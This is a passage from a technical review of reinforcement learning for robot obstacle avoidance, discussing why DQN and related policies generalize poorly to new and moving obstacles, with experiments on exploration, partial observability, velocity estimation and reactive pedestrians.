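A component that is the same everywhere has λ = 1, and one that flips sign at every step has λ = −1. With γ = 0.99, they shrink at rates of 0.01 and 1.99, so the one that flips sign disappears about 200 times faster. If training instead used the rewards actually received until the end of the episode, all components would shrink at the same rate. Temporal-difference learning therefore fits sharp differences between neighbouring situations first and broad patterns last, and the broad patterns are the ones that carry over to new situations. This analysis holds only approximately for a neural network.

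To see whether real networks behave this way, Lyle and colleagues updated a trained network on one step at a time and recorded how much its predictions for other steps changed. In a lookup table, updating one entry leaves the others unchanged. DQNs trained on Atari games with frequent rewards came to resemble a lookup table, generalizing less between situations than networks with random weights, while networks trained without rewards did not. The TurtleBot is also trained with frequent rewards, since it receives one for progress at every step. Bengio, Pineau and Precup had already reported in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) that temporal-difference learning tends to produce networks that generalize too little, and they suspected that bootstrapping was the cause.

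Distillation is a partial remedy. It trains a new network to reproduce the outputs or choices of the finished one, so the new network never has to fit the misleading early targets. Lyle and colleagues found that distilled DQNs in four Atari games changed their actions less often when noise was added to the image. They tested new game levels only with PPO policies, and distillation improved scores in several games. It is therefore unknown whether distillation would help a DQN robot handle new obstacles. Suppressing memorization during training may also be a mistake, because weak generalization between situations makes temporal-difference learning more stable.

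### The case for better exploration

In *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) argue that value-based methods generalize poorly mainly because of how they explore. In their simplest experiment, an agent learned to cross a 5-by-5 grid using a table of Q-values instead of a neural network. It always started training in one corner, with the goal at the other end of the same edge, and was then tested from a different corner. With standard random exploration, the agent quickly found the short route along the edge and kept repeating it, so the rest of the table stayed inaccurate. Even at the best setting, with random moves 90% of the time, it did badly from the new corner. An agent that favoured actions it had seldom tried reliably found the best route from both corners.

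The same experiment also provides evidence that the learning rule is a cause. Sarsa(λ), which updates the values along a whole trajectory at once, did better than Q-learning with the same random exploration. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to how quickly reward information reaches rarely visited squares. Sarsa(λ) can carry it there after a single good run, while Q-learning passes it back one step per update and needs many visits. Agents that sought out untried actions still did best overall.

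A larger test used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game for 25 million steps and were then tested on new levels. The method, EDE, trains five sets of Q-value outputs and explores actions on which the five disagree. Its median score was almost three times that of a comparable DQN variant with random exploration. The table shows results for seven of the games, with PPO for comparison.

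| Game | PPO, training levels | PPO, new levels | EDE, training levels | EDE, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 27.5 | 22.1 |
| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 1.6 | 15.9 | 13.3 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 | 24.9 | 46.9 | 49.6 |
| Chaser | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Miner | 11.7 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The result on BigFish, a game in which the player must avoid larger fish and eat smaller ones, is the most encouraging for collision avoidance. In a simplified version of the game where moving up always leads to food and away from danger during training, an agent can learn "move up" instead of "avoid the big fish". The two rules lead to the same actions until a big fish appears above the agent. Exploration might matter because running into big fish from every side during training exposes the difference between the rules.

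The last four games show different kinds of failure. EDE barely learned Miner. In Heist, it matched PPO on the training levels but lost most of its score on new ones, so better exploration did not solve generalization there. PPO's score fell from 9.2 to 3.7 in BigFish, which shows that methods not based on Q-values can also generalize poorly.

Jiang and colleagues also tested rival explanations. DQN and PPO did about equally well when each trained on a single level, which suggests that Q-learning is not simply a worse learner. Their performance differs when one network has to handle many levels.

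*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) made the value updates more stable and left exploration largely unchanged. Training was again on 200 Procgen levels for 25 million steps, and the paper reports substantial gains on new levels in BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot, the three games where EDE had done so well. Chaser, Heist and Maze remained difficult, and the paper suggests that exploration is part of the unsolved problem in those games. Because two quite different changes helped in the same games, EDE's success does not establish that poor exploration was the only cause of weak performance on new levels.

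### A wrong guess that never changes

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that several different rules can fit everything an agent has experienced in a finite set of training environments and still give different results in a new one. The agent is then uncertain which environment it is in, even if its sensors capture everything relevant.

One experiment tested the idea with pictures of clothing. A DQN had to name the item in each picture, losing a point for each wrong answer, until it was right or had used 20 guesses. After training on 10,000 pictures, it either identified the item in a new picture at once or repeated the same wrong answer until its guesses ran out. It repeated itself because the picture stayed the same between guesses, so the Q-values did too. Agents that switched to random guesses after a first mistake, or worked through the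 labels from most to least likely, did better on new pictures, though they performed the same as the DQN in training.

The network behaved badly outside its training environment even though Ghosh and colleagues had filled the replay memory in advance with every possible answer to every training picture, so poor exploration cannot explain the failure. They also used a training rule that curbs overestimation. The TurtleBot policies that turned left and right forever failed in a similar way.

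Jiang and colleagues dispute that this uncertainty is the main problem. They gave a DQN the identity of each Procgen level as an extra input, and its scores did not improve even on the training levels. This result is evidence against uncertainty as an explanation of poor training. It is only weak evidence against the argument of Ghosh and colleagues, which is about how the network performs after training, on new levels for which it has no useful identity.

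### Which cause matters for unfamiliar obstacles

The disagreement is partly about different kinds of unfamiliarity. New Procgen levels come from the same generator as the training levels, so an agent that explores well enough can encounter most of what it will need during training. The Freeway variants are a distribution shift, because they add faster traffic and new vehicles, such as buses, that the agent could not have encountered however much it explored the default road.

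Narrow training data is therefore the most basic cause of failure when a robot meets a kind of obstacle that was missing from its simulator. The results of further training on Freeway support this view, as does a PPO experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, who cut the number of training levels in Maze from 200 to 50. As training went on, the policy's score on new levels fell below that of the random policy it had started from.

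Besides the data, the outcome depends on the learning rule, which affects how well a network fills the gaps between its examples, and on exploration, which affects how much of the simulator it learns from. Better exploration should help most when the simulator contains a dangerous situation that the robot rarely reaches, such as a narrow gap beside a route it always takes. None of these experiments involved a robot or measured collisions directly, so it is uncertain how much each cause matters in navigation.

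### When caution is the best policy

When the environment is uncertain, the best action can be one that would not be best in any of the possible environments. Ghosh and colleagues prove this with a small example, adapted here to a robot facing an unfamiliar object. The safe side to pass may be the left or the right, and the robot's training fits both possibilities equally well.

| Action | Reward if left is safe | Reward if right is safe | Average |
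|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Pass on the right | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot's best choice is to wait when it doesn't know which side is safe, though it would never wait if it knew. Waiting can be better even when going ahead would probably succeed. For example, if going ahead gains 1 point in 99% of the possible environments but loses more than 99 points in the other 1%, waiting is better on average.

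A DQN would learn to wait if both cases occurred in training with identical sensor readings, because its Q-values would approach the averages in the last column. But if the left was always safe in training, the network learns a value of about 1 for passing on the left (counting only the immediate reward), and this value does not account for the case it never saw. Random moves do not make the network more cautious in unfamiliar situations, because they are equally frequent in familiar ones.

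Ghosh and colleagues trained four PPO policies on overlapping samples of the training levels, penalized disagreement between them and combined their choices. The combined policy beat ordinary PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish. EDE did worse than PPO in Maze and Heist. The difference between EDE and the combined policy in those games could come from how they treat uncertainty or from the use of PPO.

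A robot also needs a suitable action to be cautious. The TurtleBot can turn on the spot, which is close to waiting, but all ten actions of the camera robot moved it forward. Since a robot cannot wait forever, it has to use the time to learn more about the object, for instance by looking at it from another angle. A wrong label loses one point and rules out one answer, but crashing is not an acceptable way for a robot to rule out a path. To benefit from a second look, the robot's policy must also combine the new reading with earlier ones, which a network that receives only the current reading cannot do.

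## What a single sensor reading hides about a moving obstacle

Earlier readings matter most when obstacles move, because a single distance reading contains no information about speed. Suppose a robot drives at 0.5 metres per second, and its lidar, which reaches farther than the TurtleBot's, detects an obstacle 2 metres straight ahead. The reading is the same whether the obstacle is static or approaching. If it is static, the robot will reach it in 4 seconds. If it is approaching at 1.5 metres per second, the gap closes at 2 metres per second and they will collide in 1 second.

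### One Q-value for two situations

A DQN that receives only this reading must output the same Q-value for both cases. Say that driving forward is worth 0.6 if the obstacle is static, since the robot can still turn later, and −1 if it is approaching, since the robot can then escape only by turning now. Turning is worth 0.3 either way. Training pulls the Q-value toward the average of its targets. If 90% of the training cases are static, the result is

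Q(forward) = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.44

That is more than 0.3, so the robot drives forward and hits every approaching obstacle.

This failure differs from the errors on unfamiliar obstacles, because the network may have seen thousands of examples of both cases and its average over them is exactly right. Driving forward is the best choice for a robot that knows only the distance. A larger network, longer training, double DQN or PPO would not change that. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) make the general point in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* that a Q-value estimated from an incomplete observation can be arbitrarily far from the Q-value of the true situation.

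A larger collision penalty only replaces one mistake with another. If a collision is worth −3, driving forward averages 0.24 per encounter, less than the 0.3 for turning, so the robot turns away from every obstacle, including the 90% that are static. In the original example, always driving forward averages 0.44. A robot that knew the obstacle's speed would average 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.57.

The average also depends on the mix of obstacles in training. If half the obstacles approach once the robot is in use, driving forward is worth −0.2, but the network still outputs 0.44 and the robot crashes in half its encounters. If more than about 19% had approached in training, the robot would have learned to turn away every time.

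### What a second reading adds

A second reading 0.1 seconds later separates the two cases. If the distance falls from 2.00 to 1.95 metres, the gap is closing at 0.5 metres per second, which is the robot's speed, so the obstacle is static. If it falls from 2.00 to 1.80 metres, the gap is closing at 2 metres per second, so the obstacle is approaching at 1.5 metres per second. A network that receives both readings can learn a separate Q-value for each case, so the robot can turn only when necessary.

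Sensor error makes it harder to tell a static obstacle from an approaching one. If each reading can be wrong by 5 centimetres, the measured change between two readings can be wrong by 10. A static obstacle can then seem to come up to 15 centimetres closer, and an approaching one as little as 10, so either could produce a measured change of 12 centimetres. A longer interval between readings makes the difference clearer but leaves less time to react. After half a second, the approaching obstacle is only a metre away and half the time for avoiding it has gone.

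The robot's own movement also makes successive readings harder to compare. When the robot turns, each beam sweeps across the scene and the measured distances change even if nothing else moves. An obstacle crossing from the side can enter a beam between two readings, which looks like a sudden approach. The network therefore has to learn how the robot's actions change the readings before it can infer how the obstacle is moving.

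### Stacked frames and memory

The simplest way to provide earlier readings is frame stacking, which gives the network the last few sensor readings together. DQN has used it since its early work on video games, where the usual input is the last four screens. A single screen of Pong shows the ball's position but not its direction. Hausknecht and Stone found no game among the 49 in the standard DQN test set that was still partially observable with four screens.

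However, four lidar scans taken 0.1 seconds apart cover only 0.3 seconds. If a person walks behind a pillar and stays hidden for half a second, none of the scans in the stack will show them. Longer stacks make the input larger and still cover only a fixed length of time.

A recurrent network carries a set of internal numbers from one step to the next and can use them as a memory. Hausknecht and Stone replaced one layer of a DQN with a recurrent layer called an LSTM and gave the network one screen at a time. They tested it on a version of Pong in which each screen had a 50% chance of being blank. The recurrent network scored 12.1 and the ordinary DQN scored −9.9.

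Across ten games in which some screens were blank, the recurrent network did significantly better than the non-recurrent one only in Pong, and significantly worse in Beam Rider. It had a more general advantage when both networks trained on normal screens and then faced blank ones, because it kept more of its score. That is encouraging for a robot whose sensors sometimes miss an obstacle, but the test hid familiar objects and did not introduce new ones.

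Later work on obstacle avoidance found memory to be a less reliable substitute for velocity. *Missing Velocity in Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared agents that received obstacle velocities with agents that had to infer them. Frame stacking and recurrence both helped considerably when the agent had to anticipate a single trajectory, but neither reliably made up for the missing velocities when it had to anticipate and prioritize several obstacles.

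A recent PPO policy did much better with positions alone. In *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined a recurrent network with one that models how nearby pedestrians affect each other. The robot reached its goal in 94% to 99% of simulated episodes with 20 pedestrians. Memory can therefore make up for missing velocities in a crowd if the rest of the network suits the task. However, the policy received each pedestrian's exact relative position, which is much easier to track over time than a set of lidar distances.

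### Velocity as an input

Another approach is to have a separate program estimate each obstacle's velocity for the policy, which then depends on how good the estimate is. *RUMOR* (Martinez-Baselga, Riazuelo and Montano, 2025) measured this dependence in a simulated 6-by-6-metre space. It compared policies given the obstacles' true positions and velocities with policies given estimates from a tracking program, which used lidar scans and assumed that each obstacle kept a constant velocity between updates.

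The table gives success rates for a D3QN variant, the paper's own planner trained with SAC, and the handwritten dynamic window approach. Neither the D3QN variant nor this version of the SAC planner has acceleration limits.

| Planner | 6 obstacles, true states | 6 obstacles, tracked | 12 obstacles, true states | 12 obstacles, tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3QN variant | 91% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
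| SAC planner | 94% | 78% | 82% | 58% |
| Dynamic window | 69% | 70% | 44% | 46% |

The D3QN variant lost 19 percentage points with six obstacles and 28 with twelve, even though it trained separately for each setting and so could adapt to the tracker's errors. With tracked obstacles, it did only slightly better than the dynamic window planner, which uses the scan directly and treats every obstacle as stationary. Most of the benefit of learning in this test depended on information that a real robot doesn't have.

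Wrong velocities are only part of the reason, because the tracker also misplaces obstacles and loses those hidden behind others. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues did not test these errors separately. The absolute rates are specific to a hard test in which the obstacles never made way for the robot.

### Predicting how close the obstacle will come

A policy can also receive a prediction of the danger itself. Ships and aircraft have long used two numbers for this: the time until two vehicles are closest to each other and the distance between them at that moment. If p is the obstacle's position relative to the robot and v is its relative velocity, and both keep moving as they are,

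time = −(p · v) / |v|², distance = |p + v · time|

For the obstacle straight ahead, the time is 4 seconds if it is static and 1 second if it is approaching, and the distance is zero in both cases. If the approaching obstacle were one metre to the side, the time would still be 1 second but the distance would be one metre. The two numbers therefore distinguish an obstacle that will hit the robot from one that will pass beside it.

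The formula assumes constant velocity, so it fails if the obstacle turns or changes speed. Hart, Waltz and Okhrin (2023), in *Two-step dynamic obstacle avoidance*, replaced this assumption with an LSTM that predicts an obstacle's path from its last ten positions. They calculated the two numbers from the predicted path and gave them to agents trained with recurrent versions of TD3 and SAC. Each agent had to pass ten obstacles that swerved at random or weaved from side to side.

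The predictions roughly halved the number of collisions with both algorithms. The simulation counted a collision whenever the agent passed an obstacle on the wrong side, which is stricter than physical contact. The agents without the predictions already had a memory of ten earlier observations, so the result is further evidence that memory alone isn't always enough. But Hart and colleagues did not test an agent that used the constant-velocity formula, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from anticipating turns and how much from having any estimate of collision risk.

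*Deep Reinforcement Learning with anticipatory reward in LSTM for Collision Avoidance* (2025) tries a similar idea with DQN, using two TurtleBot 3 robots that share a 2.5-metre square and make one decision per second. In its reference experiment, each robot moves at 0.25 metres per second, so two robots meeting head-on come half a metre closer between decisions. The penalty for being near an obstacle begins at 0.45 metres, so a robot can go from no penalty to a collision in one step. At one decision per second, anticipating the other robot's movement matters more than reacting to its current distance.

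### What the past cannot reveal

All of these remedies extrapolate from what the obstacle has already done. A person standing still produces the same readings as a pillar until they start walking. If someone on course to pass a metre to the side turns toward the robot, every earlier reading supports the wrong prediction. A learned predictor can anticipate a turn only if similar movements came before turns in its training data. Hart and colleagues explicitly assume that obstacles behave much as they did when the predictor was trained.

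When an obstacle emerges from behind another, the robot has no earlier readings of it. If the approaching obstacle first appears at one metre instead of two, the robot has half a second left, and it needs part of that to take a second reading. In *CoopUQ* (2026), two real robots worked together to forecast pedestrian movements and succeeded in 88% to 100% of runs, depending on the number of pedestrians. A comparison method averaged 58%, often colliding because it reacted only once a hidden pedestrian had come fully into view. DQN has the same limit, since no learning algorithm can give a robot readings of something its sensors cannot reach. The robot can still learn to slow down near a blind corner if people sometimes walked out from such corners in training.

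### Hidden, random and reacting

Papers often use the same words for three different difficulties. Hidden velocity is a case of partial observability, because the obstacle has a velocity but the robot's input doesn't contain it. When motion is random, even a robot that knows an obstacle's exact position and velocity cannot know whether the obstacle will turn left or right. A reacting obstacle, such as a person or another robot, changes its motion in response to what the robot does.

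Averaging over outcomes is a mistake when a single reading hides the obstacle's velocity, because a second reading would reveal it. More memory helps in that case. But if an approaching obstacle swerves aside half the time without warning, driving forward has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.2, and this average is the correct basis for the decision because no sensor could improve on it. To handle such random motion, the robot needs more clearance or a lower speed.

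An environment is stationary, in the strict sense, if the same action in the same true situation always gives the same outcome probabilities. An obstacle's hidden velocity doesn't violate this condition, because it is still part of the true situation. Random motion doesn't either, as long as its probabilities stay fixed. An obstacle that reacts to the robot can also be part of a stationary environment. If a person always steps aside when the robot comes within a metre, the robot can learn that rule like any other consequence of its actions.

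The environment becomes non-stationary when the rule governing how obstacles move changes. This happens if two robots learn at the same time, because each one's behaviour changes as the other trains, if people gradually discover that the robot always gives way, or if obstacles behave differently after training. Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023) use the term more loosely in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO policies among cylinders that moved to random positions at constant velocity, and they describe the environment as both non-stationary and partially observable. Strictly, it is partially observable but stationary, because the cylinders follow the same rule throughout.

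DQN trains on past steps stored in its replay memory. Old steps remain as valid as new ones in a stationary environment, but if another robot is also learning, the memory contains steps from when that robot behaved differently. The network then keeps training on outcomes that no longer occur. PPO is less affected because it trains only on fresh experience.

### People who step aside

A policy trained in a simulator where everyone avoids the robot can learn that driving toward people is safe, because doing so rarely ends in a collision there. Giving the policy a person's velocity doesn't correct this, because the danger depends on how that person will respond to the robot.

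Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, tested how strong this effect is. They trained policies with a version of PPO that limits how far the robot may intrude into the areas where pedestrians are or may soon be. They trained some policies among 20 simulated pedestrians who avoided the robot and others among 20 who ignored it, then tested each policy in both crowds. The policies already had a memory and received a predicted path for each pedestrian. The table gives their success rates.

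| Pedestrians in the test | Trained with people who avoid the robot | Trained with people who ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the robot | 99.07% | 99.92% |
| Ignore the robot | 50.48% | 96.93% |

The policies trained among cooperative pedestrians looked almost perfect when people cooperated, but collided in 49.52% of episodes when people did not. Training with people who ignored the robot avoided this failure and, in this test, did not reduce success among cooperative people.

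Real crowds include both people who respond to a robot and people who don't. Shen, Chen and colleagues simulated this by varying how likely pedestrians were to respond when the robot was in view. As the average probability fell from 0.7 to 0.5 and then 0.3, their PPO policy's success rate fell from 99% to 97% and 94%. SARL, an older method that, like DQN, learns values and chooses from a finite list of actions, fell from 88% to 79% and 73%. ORCA, a handwritten rule by which each party does its share of the avoiding, fell from 97% to 78%. The PPO policy had an advantage because its training gradually reduced the probability from 0.8 to zero, a range that covered all three test crowds.

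Many groups now train with pedestrians who do not react to the robot. *Advantage-Driven Explicit Memory for Social Navigation* (2026) does this to keep the policy from relying too much on the crowd to avoid collisions. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) makes the robot invisible to pedestrians during training but lets them react during evaluation. In *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026), a policy trained on recorded pedestrian paths, which could not respond to the robot, succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on a real robot, while a version trained with reactive simulated pedestrians succeeded in 15 of 20. With so few trials, that difference could be due to chance.

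The policy trained on recordings failed once, in a situation like the example at the start of this section. The real robot could not exceed 0.5 metres per second, well below its usual speeds in training. It did not have time to get out of an approaching person's way, so predicting the collision would not have been enough to prevent it.

Measurements of real people also support training with uncooperative people. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) compared how much people and robots moved to avoid each other at two sites. People did less of the avoiding than the robot at both sites, and at one they did not cooperate at all on average. The paper suggests that the smaller robot used there was easier to ignore. If so, a policy that works on a large robot could be less safe on a small one, even with the same sensors and software.

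A DQN trained only around pedestrians who step aside should also learn a high Q-value for driving toward them, though none of these experiments compares DQNs trained with and without such pedestrians.

### Crowds that change after training

Pedestrians who never react can still behave in unfamiliar ways. When Yao and colleagues let 20% of the simulated pedestrians walk at up to 2 metres per second, their main policy's success rate fell from 96.93% to 87.17%. The rate was 94.13% when pedestrians walked in tight groups.

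A year later, Li, Guo and Li (2026) ran harder tests on that method in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* and compared it with their own, which also uses PPO with a limit on risk. In the crossing test, 11 or 12 people walk across the robot's route at about 1.8 metres per second. In the merging test, 10 to 14 people converge from both sides into a narrow stream. In the third test, 75% of pedestrians speed up partway through an episode, from 0.8 to 1.8 times their normal speed. Training had varied walking speed by only 20% in either direction.

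| Test | Success, Yao and colleagues | Success, Li and colleagues | Collisions, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 97.28% | 97.76% | 2.24% |
| Crossing stream | 70.64% | 77.68% | 21.36% |
| Merging stream | 77.36% | 84.80% | 13.28% |
| Sudden speed-up | 69.76% | 75.44% | 24.32% |

Even the better policy collided 6 to 11 times as often in the changed crowds. Some of those collisions may have been unavoidable, since the robot's top speed was about 1 metre per second and people in the crossing stream walked almost twice as fast. The tests did not include an ideal planner to show how many were unavoidable.

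The predictions also became less reliable. Both methods surround each predicted position with a region that should contain the pedestrian 90% of the time, and they adjust its size in response to errors. In the crossing test, Li and colleagues' regions contained the pedestrian 81% of the time on average for predictions a quarter of a second ahead. Ten seconds into the episode, the figure was 74%. Because the adjustment depends on past errors, it lags behind a sudden change, when the robot most needs an accurate estimate of its uncertainty.

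Pedestrians who behave differently from those in training can also be easier to avoid. Yao and colleagues replaced ORCA, the model that controlled their pedestrians in training, with the social force model, in which people move as if attracted by their goals and repelled by each other. Success rose to 98.96%, probably because these pedestrians turned less sharply and kept farther apart. In *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (2026), where the robot must follow a particular person through a crowd, switching to the social force model lowered the success rate of most methods. The same change in pedestrian behaviour can therefore make one task easier and another harder, and a good result with one unfamiliar crowd is weak evidence of how a policy will perform with another.

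## How much performance drops from static to moving obstacles

The pedestrians in those tests had at least moved during training. Many camera-based policies train only among stationary obstacles, so any moving obstacle is a distribution shift for them. *Air Learning* (Krishnan, Boroujerdian and colleagues, 2019) provides the most direct DQN evidence. It introduces a drone simulator and tests policies in it with and without moving obstacles. These experiments come close to measuring the effect of the shift but omit the test that would measure it directly.

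### A DQN drone in three arenas

The drone has to reach a goal in a simulated arena 50 metres square. Its DQN receives one depth image, the drone's own velocity and the relative position of the goal. It chooses among 25 actions: ten for flying forward at 1 to 5 metres per second, five for flying backward and ten for turning. Reaching the goal earns 1,000 points and a collision loses 1,000, but the reward has no term for distance from obstacles.

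One training arena had only walls, another had five to ten static obstacles, and the hardest had five static obstacles and up to five moving ones, which moved at 1 to 2.5 metres per second. The positions of goals and obstacles changed randomly in every episode. For each arena, Krishnan and colleagues tried 15 network sizes, tested them on the same 100 random layouts and kept the most successful.

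The table gives success rates for the three chosen policies. A flight succeeds if the drone reaches the goal without a collision and before its battery runs out.

| Trained with | Tested with no obstacles | Tested with static obstacles | Tested with static and moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacles | 91% | 53% | 32% |
| Static obstacles | Not reported | 84% | Not reported |
| Static and moving obstacles | 89% | 74% | 61% |

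The policy trained in the empty arena lost 38 percentage points when static obstacles appeared and another 21 when some of them moved. Clutter probably doesn't explain the second loss, since neither arena had more than ten obstacles. But this policy had trained with only walls to avoid, so its 32% with moving obstacles reflects a lack of practice with static obstacles as well as moving ones.

Training with moving obstacles helped a great deal, but the resulting policy still did 13 points worse in the moving arena than in the static one. One reason may be that a single depth image doesn't show how an obstacle is moving. The policy also did worse among static obstacles than the one trained only on those (74% against 84%), although with 100 flights per figure, that difference could be due to chance.

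The policy trained on static obstacles was not tested among moving ones. The 84% and 61% figures belong to different policies, each tested in the kind of arena it had trained in, so the 23-point difference does not measure how much a single policy loses when the obstacles move. It does suggest that the moving arena is harder to learn. A policy trained only on static obstacles might lose more than 23 points among moving ones.

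Choosing the best of 15 networks on the same layouts used for the final score makes the 91%, 84% and 61% figures slightly too high. The study measures success, flight time, energy and distance but not collisions, so readers cannot tell from the table which failed flights crashed and which took too long.

The figures also come from a fast desktop computer. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer that a drone might carry, the network for the empty arena took 396 milliseconds to choose an action instead of 11. Success was 13% lower with static obstacles and 6% lower with moving ones. Slower decisions therefore did not reduce success more with moving obstacles than with static ones in this test, perhaps because the policy already failed so often with moving obstacles.

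### More experience, and collisions that remain

Krishnan and colleagues trained for about a million steps, which may be too few when obstacles move. Andersson and Doherty (2019), in *Deep RL for Autonomous Robots*, trained a PPO policy far more on a much simpler task. Their simulated robot is a point with no inertia that sets its velocity ten times a second and can move about twice as fast as the obstacles. It has to stay near the centre of a 3-metre square while up to three round obstacles, each a metre wide, move toward random destinations.

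When the obstacles stayed in fixed places and the robot always started from nearly the same spot, PPO learned the task within 500,000 steps. With random starts and random obstacle motion, it needed at least ten times as many. The experiment changed both conditions at once, so motion accounts for only part of the increase.

After 40 million training steps, the robot still had 0.1 to 0.2 hard collisions (overlaps of more than 20%) per minute, or one every five to ten minutes. Each episode lasts 12.8 seconds, so roughly 2% to 4% of episodes would contain a hard collision, and a success rate of 96% or more could look reassuring. Training for up to 120 million steps with more cautious settings reduced the collisions only slightly. The task is probably not the cause, because networks trained to imitate a safe controller had already produced safe policies on harder versions of it.

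Andersson and Doherty traced part of the problem to how PPO explores. PPO adds random variation to its actions, and this variation has to shrink towards zero before the policy can settle. In a one-dimensional test where the robot's movements were partly random, learning became very slow once the variation was small. In another test, they started the robot near a poor position between obstacles, and four of five runs learned to stay there. Staying in such a position can leave the robot in the path of a moving obstacle.

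DQN should not have the first of these faults in the same form, because its targets ignore later random moves. It would still need the extra experience, because it would have many more situations to learn. Random obstacle motion could also worsen DQN's overestimation by making outcomes noisier.

### Policies that had trained only on static obstacles

Researchers have run the test missing from the drone study on other learning methods. *Sample Efficient Learning of Path Following and Obstacle Avoidance Behavior for Quadrotors* (Stevšić, Nägeli and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained to imitate a conventional controller. The network learned from 12 short example paths, and its only training obstacle was one static cylinder. Its input includes 40 laser distances but no information about how an obstacle is moving.

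In simulation, obstacles then crossed the quadrotor's route at gradually increasing speeds. The first collision came at 0.7 metres per second, about half of normal walking speed. A real quadrotor trained the same way avoided people who moved slowly.

The clearance in the example paths may explain why slower obstacles caused no collisions. In those paths, the quadrotor begins to swerve 3 metres before the cylinder and passes it at a distance of 1.5 metres. It averaged 1.3 metres per second in another simulated test, and at that speed it covers 3 metres in 2.3 seconds. In that time, an obstacle moving at 0.7 metres per second covers 1.6 metres, slightly more than the clearance, while one moving at 0.2 metres per second covers less than half a metre. This estimate is rough because the quadrotor keeps adjusting its course as the readings change.

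The argument does not depend on imitation learning, so a DQN trained on static obstacles should also tolerate slow-moving ones up to some speed. That speed would be lower for a policy that has learned to pass within one centimetre of obstacles.

*N2M2* (Honerkamp, Welschehold and Valada, 2023) reports more encouraging results. Its robots had a wheeled base and an arm, and had to pick up a cereal box from one table and put it down on another. A planner guided the gripper, and a policy trained with SAC drove the base around obstacles using a local map. Training contained only static obstacles. For the test, three moving obstacles replaced the static ones, without further training of the policies. Each figure below covers 250 episodes.

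| Robot | Can the base move sideways? | Success with static obstacles | Success with moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSR | Yes | 92.0% | 88.0% |
| PR2 | Yes | 97.6% | 81.6% |
| TIAGo | No | 91.6% | 50.4% |

The HSR's performance barely dropped when obstacles moved, while the TIAGo failed about half the time. The TIAGo has trouble escaping an obstacle that approaches from the side because its base, like the TurtleBot's, has to turn before it can drive away. The failures include both collisions and episodes in which the gripper strayed too far from its planned path.

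Those results come from a simplified simulator with perfect maps. When the robots had to build their maps from simulated sensors and move under realistic physics, the HSR fell from 92.4% with static obstacles to 78.8% with moving ones, a loss of 14 points instead of 4. The TIAGo fell from 85.2% to 51.2%.

The obstacles moved at only 0.1 to 0.15 metres per second, and the robots at no more than 0.2. Honerkamp and colleagues credit the good results to the robots' learned habit of keeping some distance from obstacles where possible. They suggest this habit may come from the random variation that SAC encourages and from noise added to the actions in training. That is plausible, since the reward penalised collisions but not proximity to obstacles. A DQN's random exploration would not teach the same habit, as the cliff example showed.

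### An underwater vehicle among faster obstacles

Deowan and Kelasidi (2026), in *Unified Planning–Learning Framework for Robust UUV Navigation Under Partial Observability*, report few collisions even with obstacles that move faster than their simulated underwater vehicle, which has a top speed of 0.6 metres per second. They varied the number of static obstacles from 4 to 12, the number of moving obstacles from 0 to 15 and their speed from 0.2 to 3 metres per second.

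In the 40 combinations with at most 8 static obstacles and at most 9 moving ones travelling at up to 1.5 metres per second, the vehicle succeeded in 82.8% of runs on average and collided in 1.1%. It had no collisions in 38 of them. Ten of the 40 combinations had no moving obstacles, so these averages somewhat overstate performance with moving obstacles. Performance fell mainly in the hardest settings, with many obstacles and the moving ones travelling at 3 metres per second, five times the vehicle's speed.

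On average, about 16% of runs ended in neither success nor a collision. Deowan and Kelasidi write that wider safety margins can eliminate collisions but cause more detours, stuck vehicles and timeouts. Waiting too long for a gap may be acceptable in a fish farm, but it is still a navigation failure.

The result also depends on more than the learned policy. The vehicle builds a map from sonar and depth images, stores moving obstacles in a separate layer and plans a route with plenty of clearance. It replans if an obstacle, at its current velocity, would cross that route within 2.5 seconds. A PPO policy handles the short-range steering. During training with moving obstacles, the policy also learned to copy a behaviour tree, a handwritten set of rules for choosing actions.

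In a separate comparison of 25 runs per method, PPO with the same map and planner but without such a teacher succeeded in 20% of runs and collided in 40%. The handwritten rules alone succeeded in 80% and collided in 10%, so most of the safety in this study could come from the rules and the planner. Replacing PPO with DQN might preserve much of that safety, but the study gives no reason to expect a DQN that acts directly on sensor readings to do as well.

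### Predictable and random motion

The way an obstacle moves can matter as much as its speed. In *Real-Time Motion Planning with Dynamic Hazards*, Iceland, Tuisov and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot cross a field of hazards that sweep around like the jets of garden sprinklers. The robot moves at a constant speed and picks one of seven steering angles at each step. In one version, every hazard rotates at the same fixed rate, while in the other, each hazard's rate drifts randomly between 0.5 and 1.5 times that value.

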